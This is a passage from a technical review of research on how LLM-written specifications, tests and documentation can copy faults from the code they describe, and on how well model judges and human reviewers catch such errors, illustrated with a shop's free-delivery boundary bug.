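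Both studies tested general code comprehension, and neither measured how often a misleading name ends up in a specification. Names are often right, as Shen and colleagues stress, so a model that ignored them would lose useful evidence of intent.

### Withholding the code

The surest way to prevent a model from copying the code is not to show it. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, models that saw only the description wrote correct tests 72.4% of the time, compared with 47.1% when they also saw incorrect code. If the code was correct, seeing it as well raised accuracy only slightly, to 73.9%. Hiding the code therefore gained 25.3 points when it was wrong and cost 1.5 points when it was right. If p is the share of functions that are faulty, hiding the code improves average accuracy when

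25.3p > 1.5(1 − p)

which is true if p is above about 6%.

This calculation applies to short tasks with fairly complete descriptions. On the real Java bugs that Endres and colleagues used, GPT-4 caught fewer bugs when it didn't see the faulty method. The loss is even greater if the model has no description. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) reports, from a manual check of some outputs, that StarCoder couldn't write reliable assertions when it saw only the part of a test that sets up and calls the code. It often produced several assertions, including irrelevant ones that failed on correct code.

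Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured what happens when a model writes tests from faulty code and then gets the description. They collected 6,066 faults that five models had made in short Python programs, choosing faults that few tests exposed. Depending on how they selected the tests, the inputs triggered 32% to 39% of the faults on average, but the assertions detected only about 1% to 2%.

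The researchers then kept the inputs that had triggered a fault, hid the code and asked a model to write new assertions from the task description. For tests selected by mutation score, detection rose by an average of about 7 percentage points. The largest gain, from 1.0% to 28.6%, was for faults that GPT-5-mini had made in one benchmark. For tests selected by line or branch coverage, detection didn't change. Hamidi and colleagues say they expected this because they had changed only the assertions. But they had also changed only the assertions in the mutation-selected tests, so the difference remains unexplained.

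Even the improved results are generous, because the researchers identified the inputs that triggered each fault using a correct program, which a developer wouldn't have. Detection still never rose above about 29%, which suggests that hiding the code doesn't make up for a model's difficulty in working out the right answer, or for a description that doesn't determine it.

In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) tried a similar approach on 10 real bugs in Apache Commons Lang. Ma gave five models the requirements but no code, and their assertions agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program. This is encouraging, but Ma had written each requirement by comparing the faulty and fixed code, so it described exactly the behaviour that the fix had changed. A developer who doesn't know about a bug would rarely have a requirement so specific to it.

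Replacing the code with a summary doesn't necessarily hide what the code does. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that a model's description of code still derives from that code. If the summary of the shop's function reads "returns true for totals above 50", the next model can copy the fault without seeing the function.

The implementation can also influence the specification through the checking step. *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* describes a tests-only method for companies that don't want to send confidential code to an outside model. GPT-5.4 writes the contract without seeing the implementation, but a local tool then checks the contract against both the implementation and the recorded runs. The tool explores every execution up to a limited number of loop repetitions, and any execution that violates the contract becomes new evidence for the model's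 next attempt.

On the shop's faulty function, this process could turn a faithful specification into a code-copying one:

1. The tests include orders of 20 and 60, but none of exactly 50. From a test named `freeDeliveryStartsAt50`, the model correctly infers that delivery is free when the total is 50 or more.
2. The tool checks the contract against the hidden code and finds that an order of 50 doesn't get free delivery.
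3. The model receives this result as a new observation and changes the contract to "above 50".
4. The revised contract agrees with the code and with every recorded run, so the method accepts it.

The model was never shown `total > 50`, but one result from the check was enough for it to copy the fault. Records of test runs can have the same effect before any checking. In the paper's example, a test of a bank deposit checks only that the balance has increased correctly. The record also shows an internal checksum rising by 31 times the deposit, and the model includes this in the contract. If the multiplier should have been 37, the contract would require the wrong checksum.

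The researchers state that they trust the implementation as the reference, which suits their aim of protecting old, well-tested systems against unwanted changes. Success in their results therefore means agreement with the code and the recorded runs. The method succeeded on 11 of 22 small tasks, seven at the first attempt and four after revisions. On nine others, the checking tool couldn't handle the notation in the contract, and the method used up its attempts on the other two.

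An evaluator who wants to know what the model inferred from the tests should save the model's first contract, written before any feedback, and run the paired test on that contract and the final one. If the first contract is faithful and the final one copies the fault, the feedback caused the copying.

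## Checking AI-written documentation

Developers often ask a model for documentation less formal than a contract or a test, such as a comment above a function or a description of what an old system does. Documentation also often serves as a standard for how code should behave. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), an AI agent searched about 4,000 bugs for evidence of the expected behaviour and cited documentation for 47.7% of them.

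Models that write code also follow prose closely. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) had weak models complete programs using comments written by stronger models. Comments that described a correct solution raised the solve rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points. The gain disappeared when the researchers made one step in the comments wrong.

### Why prose is harder to test than a contract

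An evaluator can run a contract on a faulty program and its corrected version and see which one violates it. But to check a sentence of documentation, a person or a model first has to turn it into a question, a test or a program, and may misread it while doing so.

Prose also mixes description with requirement. Suppose a model documents the shop's faulty delivery function as "Rewards customers who place large orders. Returns true for totals above 50." The first sentence states a purpose and the second reports what the code does, but both use the present tense. A programmer who reads "returns" as "should return" will mistake the fault for a requirement.

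Documentation can also be vague without being wrong. Like a weak specification, the sentence "Delivery is free on large orders" is true of both the faulty and the corrected function. But writers leave out details on purpose, so an evaluator can't treat every omission as a defect.

### Asking the document questions

Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026), in *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, describe a method developed at AWS AI Labs for companies that are replacing old software and need a written account of what it does. A fidelity probe is a question about the program's behaviour, paired with an answer derived from the code. The method works as follows:

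1. A model reads the code and writes questions with reference answers. In another version, a program first extracts facts from the code's structure and the model only phrases them.
2. A separate model call answers each question from the document alone. It quotes the supporting passage and says whether the document contains enough information.
3. A third call compares this answer with the reference. The result is an agreement, a contradiction if the document makes a conflicting claim, or a gap if it has no clear answer.
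4. A model revises the document to correct the contradictions and fill the gaps, and the process repeats with new questions.

Fidelity is the share of agreements:

F = agreements / (agreements + contradictions + gaps)

One of the paper's examples closely resembles the delivery rule. The code gives a 15% discount on an order of exactly 1,000. If a document says 20%, that counts as a contradiction, and if it never mentions the extra discount for premium customers, that counts as a gap.

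The main experiment used 15 COBOL programs from a public credit-card application. Erata and colleagues set aside 911 questions that the revising model never saw, and used them to score the documents before and after seven revisions:

| | Agreements | Contradictions | Gaps | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| initial documents | 535 | 120 | 256 | 0.59 |
| after seven revisions | 806 | 46 | 59 | 0.89 |

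When the reviser compared the code and document freely, without any probes, fidelity reached only 0.82. The questions evidently helped it find specific mistakes.

Revisions can also break passages that were right. If a revision repairs a share π of the failing answers and spoils a share r of the good ones, the new fidelity is

F′ = (1 − r)F + π(1 − F)

On the 13 programs that didn't depend heavily on other files, the first revision repaired 63.4% of the failures and broke 5.2% of the agreements, which raised fidelity from 0.59 to 0.82. Progress stops when a revision causes as many failures as it repairs. In the last revision, across all 15 programs, 21 answers improved and 21 got worse.

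Erata and colleagues say that fidelity measures whether the document describes the code, and that "intended changes to legacy behaviour must be recorded separately". If the shop's document correctly says "free from 50", the reference answer for an order of 50 will be "the customer pays", and the probe will report a contradiction. The reviser must then change the requirement to match the code, which raises fidelity but may erase the shop's only written record of what it intended.

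The instructions allow more caution with claims that the code doesn't support at all. The reviser may keep such a claim and note that the old system doesn't implement it. An evaluator who cares about intent could extend that option to contradictions, so that each conflict stays visible until somebody resolves it.

### What the human reviews found

An expert checked 120 probes against the COBOL source and judged 119 of the reference answers correct. The expert agreed with fewer of the model's verdicts, 93 of 120 on the initial documents and 109 of 120 on the final ones. Five of 30 edits introduced a false claim. The expert worked from judgements drafted by an AI system and changed none of the 120 drafts about reference answers, so the figure of 119 may be slightly too high.

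Fidelity can rise while a document gets worse, even as a description of the code, as one harmful edit shows. The document correctly said that leaving the administration menu takes the user to the sign-on screen. The reference answer was wrong because it did not account for an instruction that sets the destination. The reviser changed the document to match the reference answer, and the probe then counted as an agreement.

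Three specialists reviewed another 24 probes from a later run, and a majority dismissed eight as technical noise. They flagged six reference answers as wrong. A model that checked the code afterwards rejected all six objections but reported an error none of them had flagged, a confusion between 500 and 501. If the model was right, all three specialists had missed a boundary mistake like the one in the delivery function.

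A panel of five then judged 24 defects that the method had reported. A majority called 15 genuine and seven false, and the panel split evenly on the other two. Agreement between individual reviewers was barely better than chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13 on the 18 defects that all five decided). They mostly agreed about data and business rules but disagreed about navigation and screens, because they had different views on what the new system should keep, which can't be determined from the code.

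Erata and colleagues also compared their results with an independent audit of requirements for a commercial system of about 57,000 lines. Failing probes cited 33 of the 43 requirements that professional analysts had flagged (77%) and 374 of the 829 they had not (45%). The probes were therefore more likely to cite requirements with known problems, but most of the requirements they cited were ones the analysts had not flagged. Some of those may also be defective, because the audit was not exhaustive.

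The evidence is weakest for requirements that were wrong rather than incomplete. Probes reported a gap for 23 of 28 incomplete requirements, but a contradiction for only 4 of 11 wrong ones, a result that could easily be chance. The researchers later found that the documents given to the model were missing about a third of their text, which probably created some of the gaps.

### Regenerating the code from its documentation

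Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026) set a stricter standard in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*. They call a docstring, the description at the top of a Python function, equivalent to the code if a model given the docstring and the rest of the file can write a function that behaves the same way.

The tool Documentary has a model write the function from the current docstring and compare the result with the original. If they differ, the model revises the docstring and tries again, by default up to five times. In the evaluation, a docstring counted as equivalent if the function regenerated from it got the same test results as the original. Documentary produced an equivalent docstring for 127 of 238 functions (53.4%), compared with 81 (34.0%) for a single request to the model. When Documentary classified a docstring as equivalent, the tests confirmed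 this 66.4% of the time.

An equivalent docstring can still contain a false statement if the model can write the code without it. In one of the paper's examples, a function reads a list of websites that may contact a server. The generated docstring says that if no list exists, the function uses an empty one, "allowing all origins". An empty list of permitted sites would normally permit none. A model could still write the right code despite this security mistake, because the docstring also says "empty tuple".

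Documentary treats faulty code much as the probes do. Its prompts describe the existing function as the "correct implementation" and instruct the model to fix the docstring wherever the two differ. In the shop example, a developer's docstring that says "free from 50" would lead to `total >= 50`. Documentary would detect that this differs from the existing `total > 50` and rewrite the docstring to say "above 50".

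### Running tests written from comments

Tests can check individual claims more directly. *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (Kang, Milliken and Yoo, 2024) first examined 540 comments that three models wrote for Java methods. About a fifth of the comments by GPT-4, the best of the three, contained a false statement. The results of nine existing detection methods, including asking a model whether the comment and code agreed, were not significantly related to the comments' accuracy.

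They then had a model turn each comment into statements of the form "when this happens, the method does that", write three tests for each statement, and run them on the code. The comment's score is

number of passing tests − w × number of failing tests

The score worked best when w was above 10, so that one failure outweighed many passes. This makes sense because the researchers labelled a comment inaccurate if it contained even one false statement. According to one comment, for example, a method returns null for an unrecognised column, but in the test it raised an error. Rejecting comments with low scores removed 46% of the inaccurate ones and kept 72% of the accurate ones.

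Those figures leave out comments that misstated the developer's intent, because Kang and colleagues recognised that running the code can't reveal such errors. On the shop's faulty function, a test based on the comment "free from 50" would fail, giving the comment a low score, while a test based on "free above 50" would pass.

*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reports mismatches between documentation and code without deciding which is wrong. The tool generates both tests and a new implementation from the documentation. It reports a mismatch only if the existing code fails a test that the new code passes, and the new code passes every test that the existing code passes. This filters out many badly written tests, but the new code and the tests can share a misreading of the documentation.

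In a test with equal numbers of Java methods that matched their documentation and methods that didn't, 88% of CASCADE's reports were right, but it found only 21% of the inconsistencies. When one method in ten was inconsistent, which is closer to ordinary projects, the share of correct reports fell to 39%. The benchmark contains only cases where developers had corrected the documentation, so it doesn't measure how well CASCADE detects faulty code.

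CASCADE also found 13 new mismatches between documentation and code in real projects. Some were errors in the documentation, and others were errors in the code. The documentation of one Java method wrongly said that it ignored the difference between capital and lowercase letters, and the developers corrected the text. In a C# library, the documentation correctly described a method for generating random numbers in a given range, but the code crashed when the lower limit was very high.

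Such mismatches are common in documentation written by people. *DocPrism* (2025) estimates that at least 11% of non-trivial documented methods have an error in either the code or the text. But CASCADE can find a fault only if the documentation disagrees with the code. If a model has copied the shop's rule into the documentation as "free above 50", the tests pass and CASCADE reports nothing.

### Descriptions of code that contains a fault

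Two studies gave models faulty code and examined what the models wrote about it. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) made 150 small changes to 50 Python programs and checked whether the models' summaries reflected them. GPT-4's summaries reflected the change 49.3% of the time, and GPT-5.2's did 85.3% of the time.

Khatib and colleagues count a summary as a success if it reflects a change to the code, which is right for a description. But if people use the summary as a requirement, some of the summaries counted as failures are better. In one example, a function should return the smallest element of a heap, but the changed version returns the last one. GPT-4 said that both versions return the smallest element, which is wrong about the changed code but matches the intent. As models get better at describing code,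 their documentation may therefore reproduce more faults, unless they also point the faults out.

GPT-5.2 identified the changes as bugs more often than GPT-4 did. The most useful summaries both describe the current behaviour and identify the bug. For example, one summary of a sorting function that should split a list in half said that the code mistakenly divided the length by three instead of two.

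Twist and Zhang (2025), in *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, came closer to measuring whether summaries preserve intent. Eight models summarised 164 short Python functions containing deliberate bugs, then wrote new functions from their summaries. Twist and Zhang judged the new functions by running tests of the intended behaviour.

When the prompt neutrally asked for a summary, the new function was right for 26% to 45% of the bugs, depending on the model. When the prompt said the code contained a bug, the range was 52% to 65%. Asking the models to infer the expected functionality made almost no difference on average (38.3%, versus 37.9% for the neutral request).

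These results don't show how often the summaries copied a fault. A new function could also be wrong because the summary was vague or the model made a fresh mistake. It could be right because the model recognised the function's name, which the second prompt included.

### Scoring a document against two references

An evaluator can combine these methods into a version of the paired test that works on prose:

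1. Take a faulty program and its correction, and confirm from other evidence that the correction reflects the intent.
2. Run both programs on many inputs and keep those where the results differ. Turn each into a question and record both answers.
3. Have a model document the faulty program without seeing the correction or the questions.
4. Have another model answer each question from the document alone, quoting the sentence it used, or reply that the document doesn't say.
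5. Compare each answer with both recorded answers.

Running the programs avoids mistakes like the one about the administration menu, where an automatic analysis of the code's structure missed an instruction. The questions should have definite answers, such as yes or no. Erata and colleagues' comparison prompt lets a general statement that the system checks a limit count as a match for an exact threshold, which would hide the shop's fault.

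For n questions, the two scores are

F_faulty = answers that match the faulty program / n

F_corrected = answers that match the corrected program / n

The programs disagree on every question, so no answer can count towards both scores.

The delivery rule supplies only one such question: "An order comes to exactly 50. Does the customer pay for delivery?" Four documents would do as follows:

| Document | Answer | Matches |
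|---|---|---|
| "Delivery is free above 50." | yes | faulty program |
| "Delivery is free from 50." | no | corrected program |
| "Delivery is free on large orders." | doesn't say | neither |
| "Delivery is free only from 100." | yes | faulty program |

The last document matches the faulty program by accident. To detect this, the evaluator also needs control questions on which both programs agree. For example, both programs give free delivery on an order of 60, but according to this document the customer pays.

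Asking about two items at 25 each would only repeat the same question, so a larger set needs different faults. Suppose the shop has 20 faulty functions with known corrections, and the evaluator writes one question for each. A model documents every function twice, with different instructions. All the numbers here are invented:

| Result on 20 questions | "Document this function" | "Document what this function is intended to do" |
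|---|---|---|
| matches the faulty program | 11 | 4 |
| matches the corrected program | 3 | 9 |
| matches neither | 1 | 2 |
| document doesn't say | 5 | 5 |
| **F_faulty** | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| **F_corrected** | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The second instruction produces far less copying, but an ordinary fidelity score would favour the first. Suppose there are also 180 control questions, and both sets of documents answer 171 of them correctly. Against the current code, the first set scores 182 out of 200 (91%) and the second scores 175 (87.5%). Against the corrected code, the first set scores 174 (87%) and the second scores 180 (90%).

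Twenty questions are enough to illustrate the method but not to compare prompts reliably. If the two instructions were equally good and the two sets of answers were independent, a difference at least as large as 3 against 9 would still occur about one time in 12. People should also check every verdict in such a small set. In the expert's review of the initial COBOL documents, 12 of the model's 27 wrong verdicts mixed up contradictions and gaps. Here, that mistake could make a copied fault look like an omission.

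### Model judges of documentation

Many evaluations have a model grade the prose. In *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Ghrab, Dhieb and colleagues had four models grade documentation written by eight models on nine criteria, including accuracy, faithfulness and clarity. Average grades ranged from 2.70 to 4.68 out of 5. None of the criteria covers whether the code is right, so "free above 50" could get full marks for accuracy and faithfulness. The survey *From Code to Courtroom* (2025) lists the usual criteria for code summaries as language, content and usefulness to developers, which also don't cover this.

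The grades in this study are also hard to interpret. The scoring formula treats a higher hallucination score as worse, but the paper credits Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 3.52, with few hallucinations and criticises GPT-4.1-nano, which scored 1.23. The judge models came from the same families as the models that wrote the documentation, so they may have shared some of the same mistakes.

Studies differ on how closely model judges match people. The review *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026) describes several that found strong agreement, including one with correlations of 0.59 to 0.84. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compared five models with nine people on about 1,200 summaries and found that even the best model often misjudged quality. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026),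 model judges reported more errors than experts did, but were no more accurate at identifying the errors the experts had found.

The wording of the prompt also affects the model's answer. Kiecker and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini about the same methods in two ways. It detected 67% of the inconsistencies when they asked whether the code and documentation were consistent, and 54% when they asked whether there was an inconsistency.

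Even if an AI judge agreed more closely with human raters, that wouldn't show whether the documentation captures intent if the raters also saw only the code and its description. The judge also needs the requirement. The evaluator can then ask it to quote any sentence in the documentation that conflicts with the requirement, so a person can check those sentences.

### Marking what is observed, required or unknown

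An accurate description of faulty code is useful to a reader who knows the intent. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) examined bugs in model-written programs and found that describing the code in prose would make most of them visible, 156 of 191 for one model and 169 of 203 for another. The description becomes harmful when a reader takes it for a requirement, so the text should show which it is:

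| Status | Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| observed | "In the current version, customers pay for delivery on an order of exactly 50." | the code or a recorded run |
| required | "Delivery must be free on orders of 50 or more." | a source other than the code, such as the shop's written rules |
| unknown | "No source says whether an order of exactly 50 should qualify." | a list of the sources checked |

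Developers sometimes mark status informally. In Kang and colleagues' study, a developer commented that a method "currently" supported only four kinds of compression. The model wrote instead that the caller must choose an option from a longer list, omitting both the limit and the word that marked it as temporary.

Labels also let the evaluator ask, for each fault, what the program does and what it should do. The first answer comes from the faulty program and the second from the corrected one. A document with labelled claims can be right about both, whereas an unlabelled claim such as "Returns true for totals above 50" gives the same answer to both questions. The evaluator should check the labels as well, because a model can label a copied fault "required". Each claim labelled "required" should come with a quotation from its source so that somebody can check it.

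A vague hedge such as "this appears to" may not stop a coding agent from relying on a mistaken comment. When Pan and colleagues rewrote correct comments in a hedged style, the comments still helped the models that read them. Those models may follow hedged mistakes just as readily, so a coding agent probably needs explicit instructions not to treat an "observed" sentence as a requirement.

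## How well people judge inferred specifications

Experiments suggest that reviewers often can't tell wrong specifications from right ones. A common remedy for copied faults depends on their being able to, because it has a person check each specification before anyone relies on it.

### Judging assertions against correct code

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. They took 26 short functions from the HumanEval benchmark and paired each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition, which GPT models had written for a study by Endres and colleagues. Each participant saw 10 functions, each with its description and one postcondition, judged whether the postcondition was correct and how fully it covered the function's behaviour, and said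 how confident they were.

Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their average confidence was around 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions improved accuracy. Time may have mattered more, since participants who caught an incorrect postcondition spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who wrongly accepted one.

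One function, `common`, returns the sorted elements that two lists share, listing each element once. The incorrect postcondition required the result to keep any repeats from the first list, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it would reject the right answer, [1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the mistake.

The results for `common` and four other functions show that this was not simply a habit of agreeing:

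| Function | Accepted the correct postcondition | Accepted the incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 92% | 90% |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 82% |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 18% |
| `any_int` | 82% | 25% |
| `choose_num` | 61% | 40% |

For the first three functions, people's verdicts hardly depended on whether the postcondition was correct. Most people accepted both versions for `common` and rejected both for `match_parens`, so they may have been reacting to how the assertion looked. The researchers selected the three functions with the largest gaps between the two accuracy figures and the two with the smallest, so all five are extreme cases. Each percentage is also based on few judgements, about 14 on average across the experiment.

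Kaufman and colleagues found that written comments explaining postconditions gave no significant benefit overall, although they had expected them to help. They showed some postconditions without a comment and others with a comment that was exact, too strict, too loose, or both added and omitted conditions. Even exact comments did not reliably improve on having none. Participants were significantly less accurate with loose comments than with exact ones. They were also more confident with loose comments than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5), although their accuracy was, if anything, lower (54.3% against 62.7%).

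The researchers are more optimistic about people's ability to recognise weak specifications, and conclude that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness. Participants' ratings of how much a correct postcondition covered rose with the share of faulty programs it could detect. But the correlation was only 0.18, so a reviewer's impression would be a poor way to find the weak specifications in a set.

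### How reviewers reach a verdict

Kaufman and colleagues then asked 10 more programmers to think aloud while judging postconditions for the five functions in the table, which gave 50 responses. In 31 of them, the programmer started from the description or comment and then used the code to confirm that understanding. The researchers identified five ways of reaching a verdict:

- comparing the clauses of the postcondition with those of the function
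- tracing the logic of the postcondition
- trying an example that should pass
- trying an example that should fail
- relying on intuition

Programmers relied on intuition in 12 responses and got seven of them wrong, which accounts for most of the 11 wrong answers in the exercise. They mostly used failing examples, the most demanding check, to confirm a suspicion they already had. They could therefore skip that check when a postcondition seemed plausible and raised no suspicion.

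Comparing clauses seemed to make the task easier. For example, one programmer noticed at once that a postcondition lacked the function's requirement that all inputs be whole numbers. But this strategy fails when the specification copies a fault, because the clauses then match.

The main experiment can't show how often reviewers would miss such a case, because the researchers told participants to assume the function was correct. Under that instruction, accepting the shop's code-copying postcondition would be the right answer. The 49% figure therefore measures how well people check an assertion against code, and is weak evidence of whether they would notice when both are wrong.

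### How many wrong specifications survive a review

Suppose a model proposes 100 specifications, of which 20 are wrong, and reviewers perform as they did in the experiment. They accept 73.9% of the 80 correct ones, or about 59, and 51% of the 20 wrong ones, or about 10. Of the 69 they accept, roughly 15% are wrong. The review halves the number of wrong specifications but also rejects 21 correct ones.

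In general, if w is the share of proposals that are wrong, a is the share of right ones that reviewers accept and b is the share of wrong ones they accept, the share of accepted specifications that are wrong is

wb / (wb + (1 − w)a)

The share of accepted conditions that are wrong depends heavily on w, the share of all inferred conditions that are wrong. Hellendoorn and colleagues had people label conditions inferred by Daikon, and 57% of the relevant ones were invalid. At that rate, with the same reviewers, about 48% of the accepted conditions would be wrong.

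The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same outside the experiment. Half the postconditions in the experiment were incorrect, and reviewers who seldom see an incorrect one may become less watchful. Real specifications are often longer, but reviewers may also know the code better. The calculation also assumes that one person reviews each specification and that nobody repairs the rejected ones.

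A second reviewer would help if the two made independent mistakes. Requiring both to accept a specification would then leave about 44 right ones and 5 wrong ones, so 11% would be wrong. But people tend to miss the same errors. Nine out of ten people accepted the incorrect postcondition for `common`, so a second reviewer would probably have accepted it too.

The most important assumption is about what kind of mistake the wrong specifications contain. Suppose all 20 copy faults in the code, and reviewers who compare them with the code accept them as often as they accept correct ones. Reviewers would then accept about 15 of them along with the 59 correct ones, so 20% of the accepted specifications would be wrong, the same share as before the review. Nobody has measured this acceptance rate for model-written contracts, but the example shows how even a careful review against the code could fail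 to reduce the share of wrong specifications.

### Earlier experiments

Researchers found similar problems before language models wrote specifications. In *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012) asked 30 students to classify invariants that Daikon had inferred for three Java classes, a task that an earlier study had described as relatively easy. The students misclassified an average of 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct invariants and 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect ones, depending on the class and the group of students.

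Staats and colleagues also told participants to assume that the program was correct. They presented the task as regression testing, where the program "should do what it already does", to keep intent out of the experiment. They removed Daikon's preconditions because a precondition represents the intended use of a method, which a tester can't know from the code. Their results therefore have the same limit as those of Kaufman and colleagues. They also couldn't explain why some people did better than others. Neither years of experience nor grades correlated strongly with accuracy, and program size had no clear effect.

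In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked people to check specifications against a goal instead of a program. The 62 participants saw the starting position in a game of capture the flag and a formal specification of how a team of robots could move, and decided whether every plan that met the specification would win. Choosing from three possible answers, they were right 45% of the time on average. They were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the team to lose. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, which fits the later finding that comments don't help much.

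The closest evidence on copied faults comes from an experiment with generated tests. Honfi and Micskei (2017), in *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests*, planted faults in two open-source C# projects and used a tool to generate tests from the faulty code, so some of the tests required faulty behaviour. Each of 54 graduate students then classified 15 tests as right or wrong according to the comments describing the methods. The students could also run and debug the code.

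The median student misclassified 33% of the tests that copied a fault and 25% of the correct ones. Only two students classified all 15 tests correctly. A later paper by the same researchers, *Classifying generated white-box tests* (2019), added a replication and reported a median misclassification rate of 20% for 106 students across four projects. The students spent about two minutes on each test.

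In the two original projects, the students caught an average of 77% of the fault-copying tests and accepted 80% of the correct ones for a Bitcoin library, compared with 60% and 77% for a mathematics library. If 20 in 100 specifications were wrong, those rates would leave 7% of the accepted ones wrong for the Bitcoin library and 12% for the mathematics library, down from 15% in the earlier calculation. The written standard may not explain the improvement, because the students also had concrete tests to judge and could run the code, so the experiments aren't directly comparable.

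Gaps in the comments caused some of the mistakes, because reviewers can't reliably judge a boundary case that the comments don't specify. Many students missed a fault in the input check of a function that counts combinations. The mathematical definition implied the check, but the comment didn't mention it. Another mistake involved a test that correctly expected infinity for a number too large to compute. The comment said only that such numbers would overflow, and the researchers suspect that students expected an error instead.

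Experts also miss errors when they review specifications. Lahiri reports that automated checks on a set of expert-labelled formal specifications found five errors that the labellers had missed: three wrong labels and two specifications that contradicted the intended behaviour because of copy-and-paste mistakes.

### The case for asking people

Despite these results, some questions need a person to answer them. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* found that between 44% and 47% of the bugs visible in a prose account of the code arose because the user's request had left something open. For instance, a model might discard records that the user wanted to keep. More automatic checking against the same request wouldn't settle such a question, but the user could often answer it immediately.

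The bugs were also easy to locate. For 86% to 91% of the visible bugs, the faulty line of prose and a few lines around it were enough to judge the behaviour. However, the two programmers who decided which bugs were visible also had the failing tests and error messages, so they knew something was wrong. An ordinary reviewer would have to notice the problem without that help, so the study's results are an upper limit on what reviewers would find.

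To direct the reader's attention, the researchers built a tool that translates Python into structured English, mostly by fixed rules. A model compares the translation with the user's original request, and the user then answers questions about suspected mismatches instead of reading the whole translation. The share of programs that passed all their tests rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and benchmark.

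The researchers measured those gains with simulated users. They gave a language model the correct program and had it answer the tool's questions, so the results show what happens when the reviewer knows the intent. They also ran a study with eight real people, four of them experienced programmers, and pass rates with the tool were between those for the two models in the simulations. This is encouraging, but each person used the tool on only two tasks. Reviewers' attention is also a constraint. With GPT-5.4, the tool asked about 9 questions per ordinary task but 86 per finance task, and only 55% to 66% of the questions led to a change in the code.

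### Review designs that researchers have tested

Asking people about a specific input is the best-supported alternative to showing them a whole specification. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 programmers three tasks, each with five candidate programs, at most one of which was correct. In one condition, participants saw all five programs immediately. In another, they first judged whether the expected outputs of two tests were right, and the tool removed the programs that were inconsistent with their answers. In the third, they supplied the expected outputs themselves.

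| Method | Tasks completed correctly | Reported mental load, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| see all the programs | 40% | 45 |
| approve or reject an output | 84% | 28 |
| supply the output | 64% | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the improvement to 64% was not. Some of the benefit came from having fewer programs to inspect, so the experiment doesn't isolate how well people judge specifications. It does suggest that concrete questions are easier to answer than general ones.

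One task shows the risk that people will approve an output because the tool displays it. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that answer approved it. When the tool hid the output, half the participants wrongly answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if the tool had displayed it. People don't accept every output they see, though. In another task, everyone rejected two wrong outputs.

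Reviewers made more mistakes when the answer was hidden, but hiding it also revealed a misunderstanding that the approval question had concealed. When reviewers split evenly between 0 and 3, the evaluator knows that the requirement needs discussion. If they all approve an answer they were shown, the evaluator can't tell whether they worked it out or merely found it plausible.

Reviewers have limited patience, so the questions should be ones whose answers matter. Fakhoury and colleagues rank each test by how evenly it divides the candidate programs. If p candidates pass the test and f fail it, the score is

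min(p, f) / max(p, f)

The same formula can rank questions about specifications. Suppose a model writes five specifications of the shop's delivery rule. Two give free delivery on an order of 50 and three don't, so a question about that order scores 2/3. If all five agree that an order of 20 doesn't qualify, a question about it scores 0, and the reviewer doesn't need to see it.

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes PICK, a tool built around disagreements of this kind. A model turns the user's description into several formal expressions. PICK compares them mathematically, generates concrete cases on which they differ, and asks the user to rate those cases. In experiments, this worked significantly better than showing people the expressions themselves, and it helped them discover when none of the candidates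 was right. The method needs a language in which a computer can work out exactly how two expressions differ, which is harder for general program contracts. The researchers applied it to text patterns, access-control policies and a logic for describing sequences of events.

Asking only about disagreements misses any error that all the candidates copy from the same faulty code. If all five delivery specifications use "above 50", every possible order scores 0 and the reviewer never gets a question about 50.

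### Designs that remain proposals

Writing some candidate specifications from the code and others from the documentation alone could avoid that weakness. If the documentation reads "free from 50", the two groups will disagree at 50, where the fault lies. Researchers have tested these ideas separately, but the experiments described here did not test them together on faults copied from the code.

Hiding the code until the reviewer has answered is also only a proposal. Fakhoury and colleagues' participants answered the test questions before seeing any programs, but the researchers didn't compare this with showing the programs first. Staats and colleagues' participants wrote five invariants before seeing Daikon's, but they all had the code in front of them. A direct test would give two groups the same requirements and the same faulty functions. One group would predict the outputs before seeing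 the code, and the other after seeing it. Comparing how many copied faults each group caught would show whether the order matters.

Even when the code is hidden, the reviewer has to know the shop's rule or be able to ask someone who does. The reviewer should also have an "I don't know" option, because a forced guess could eliminate the correct specification.

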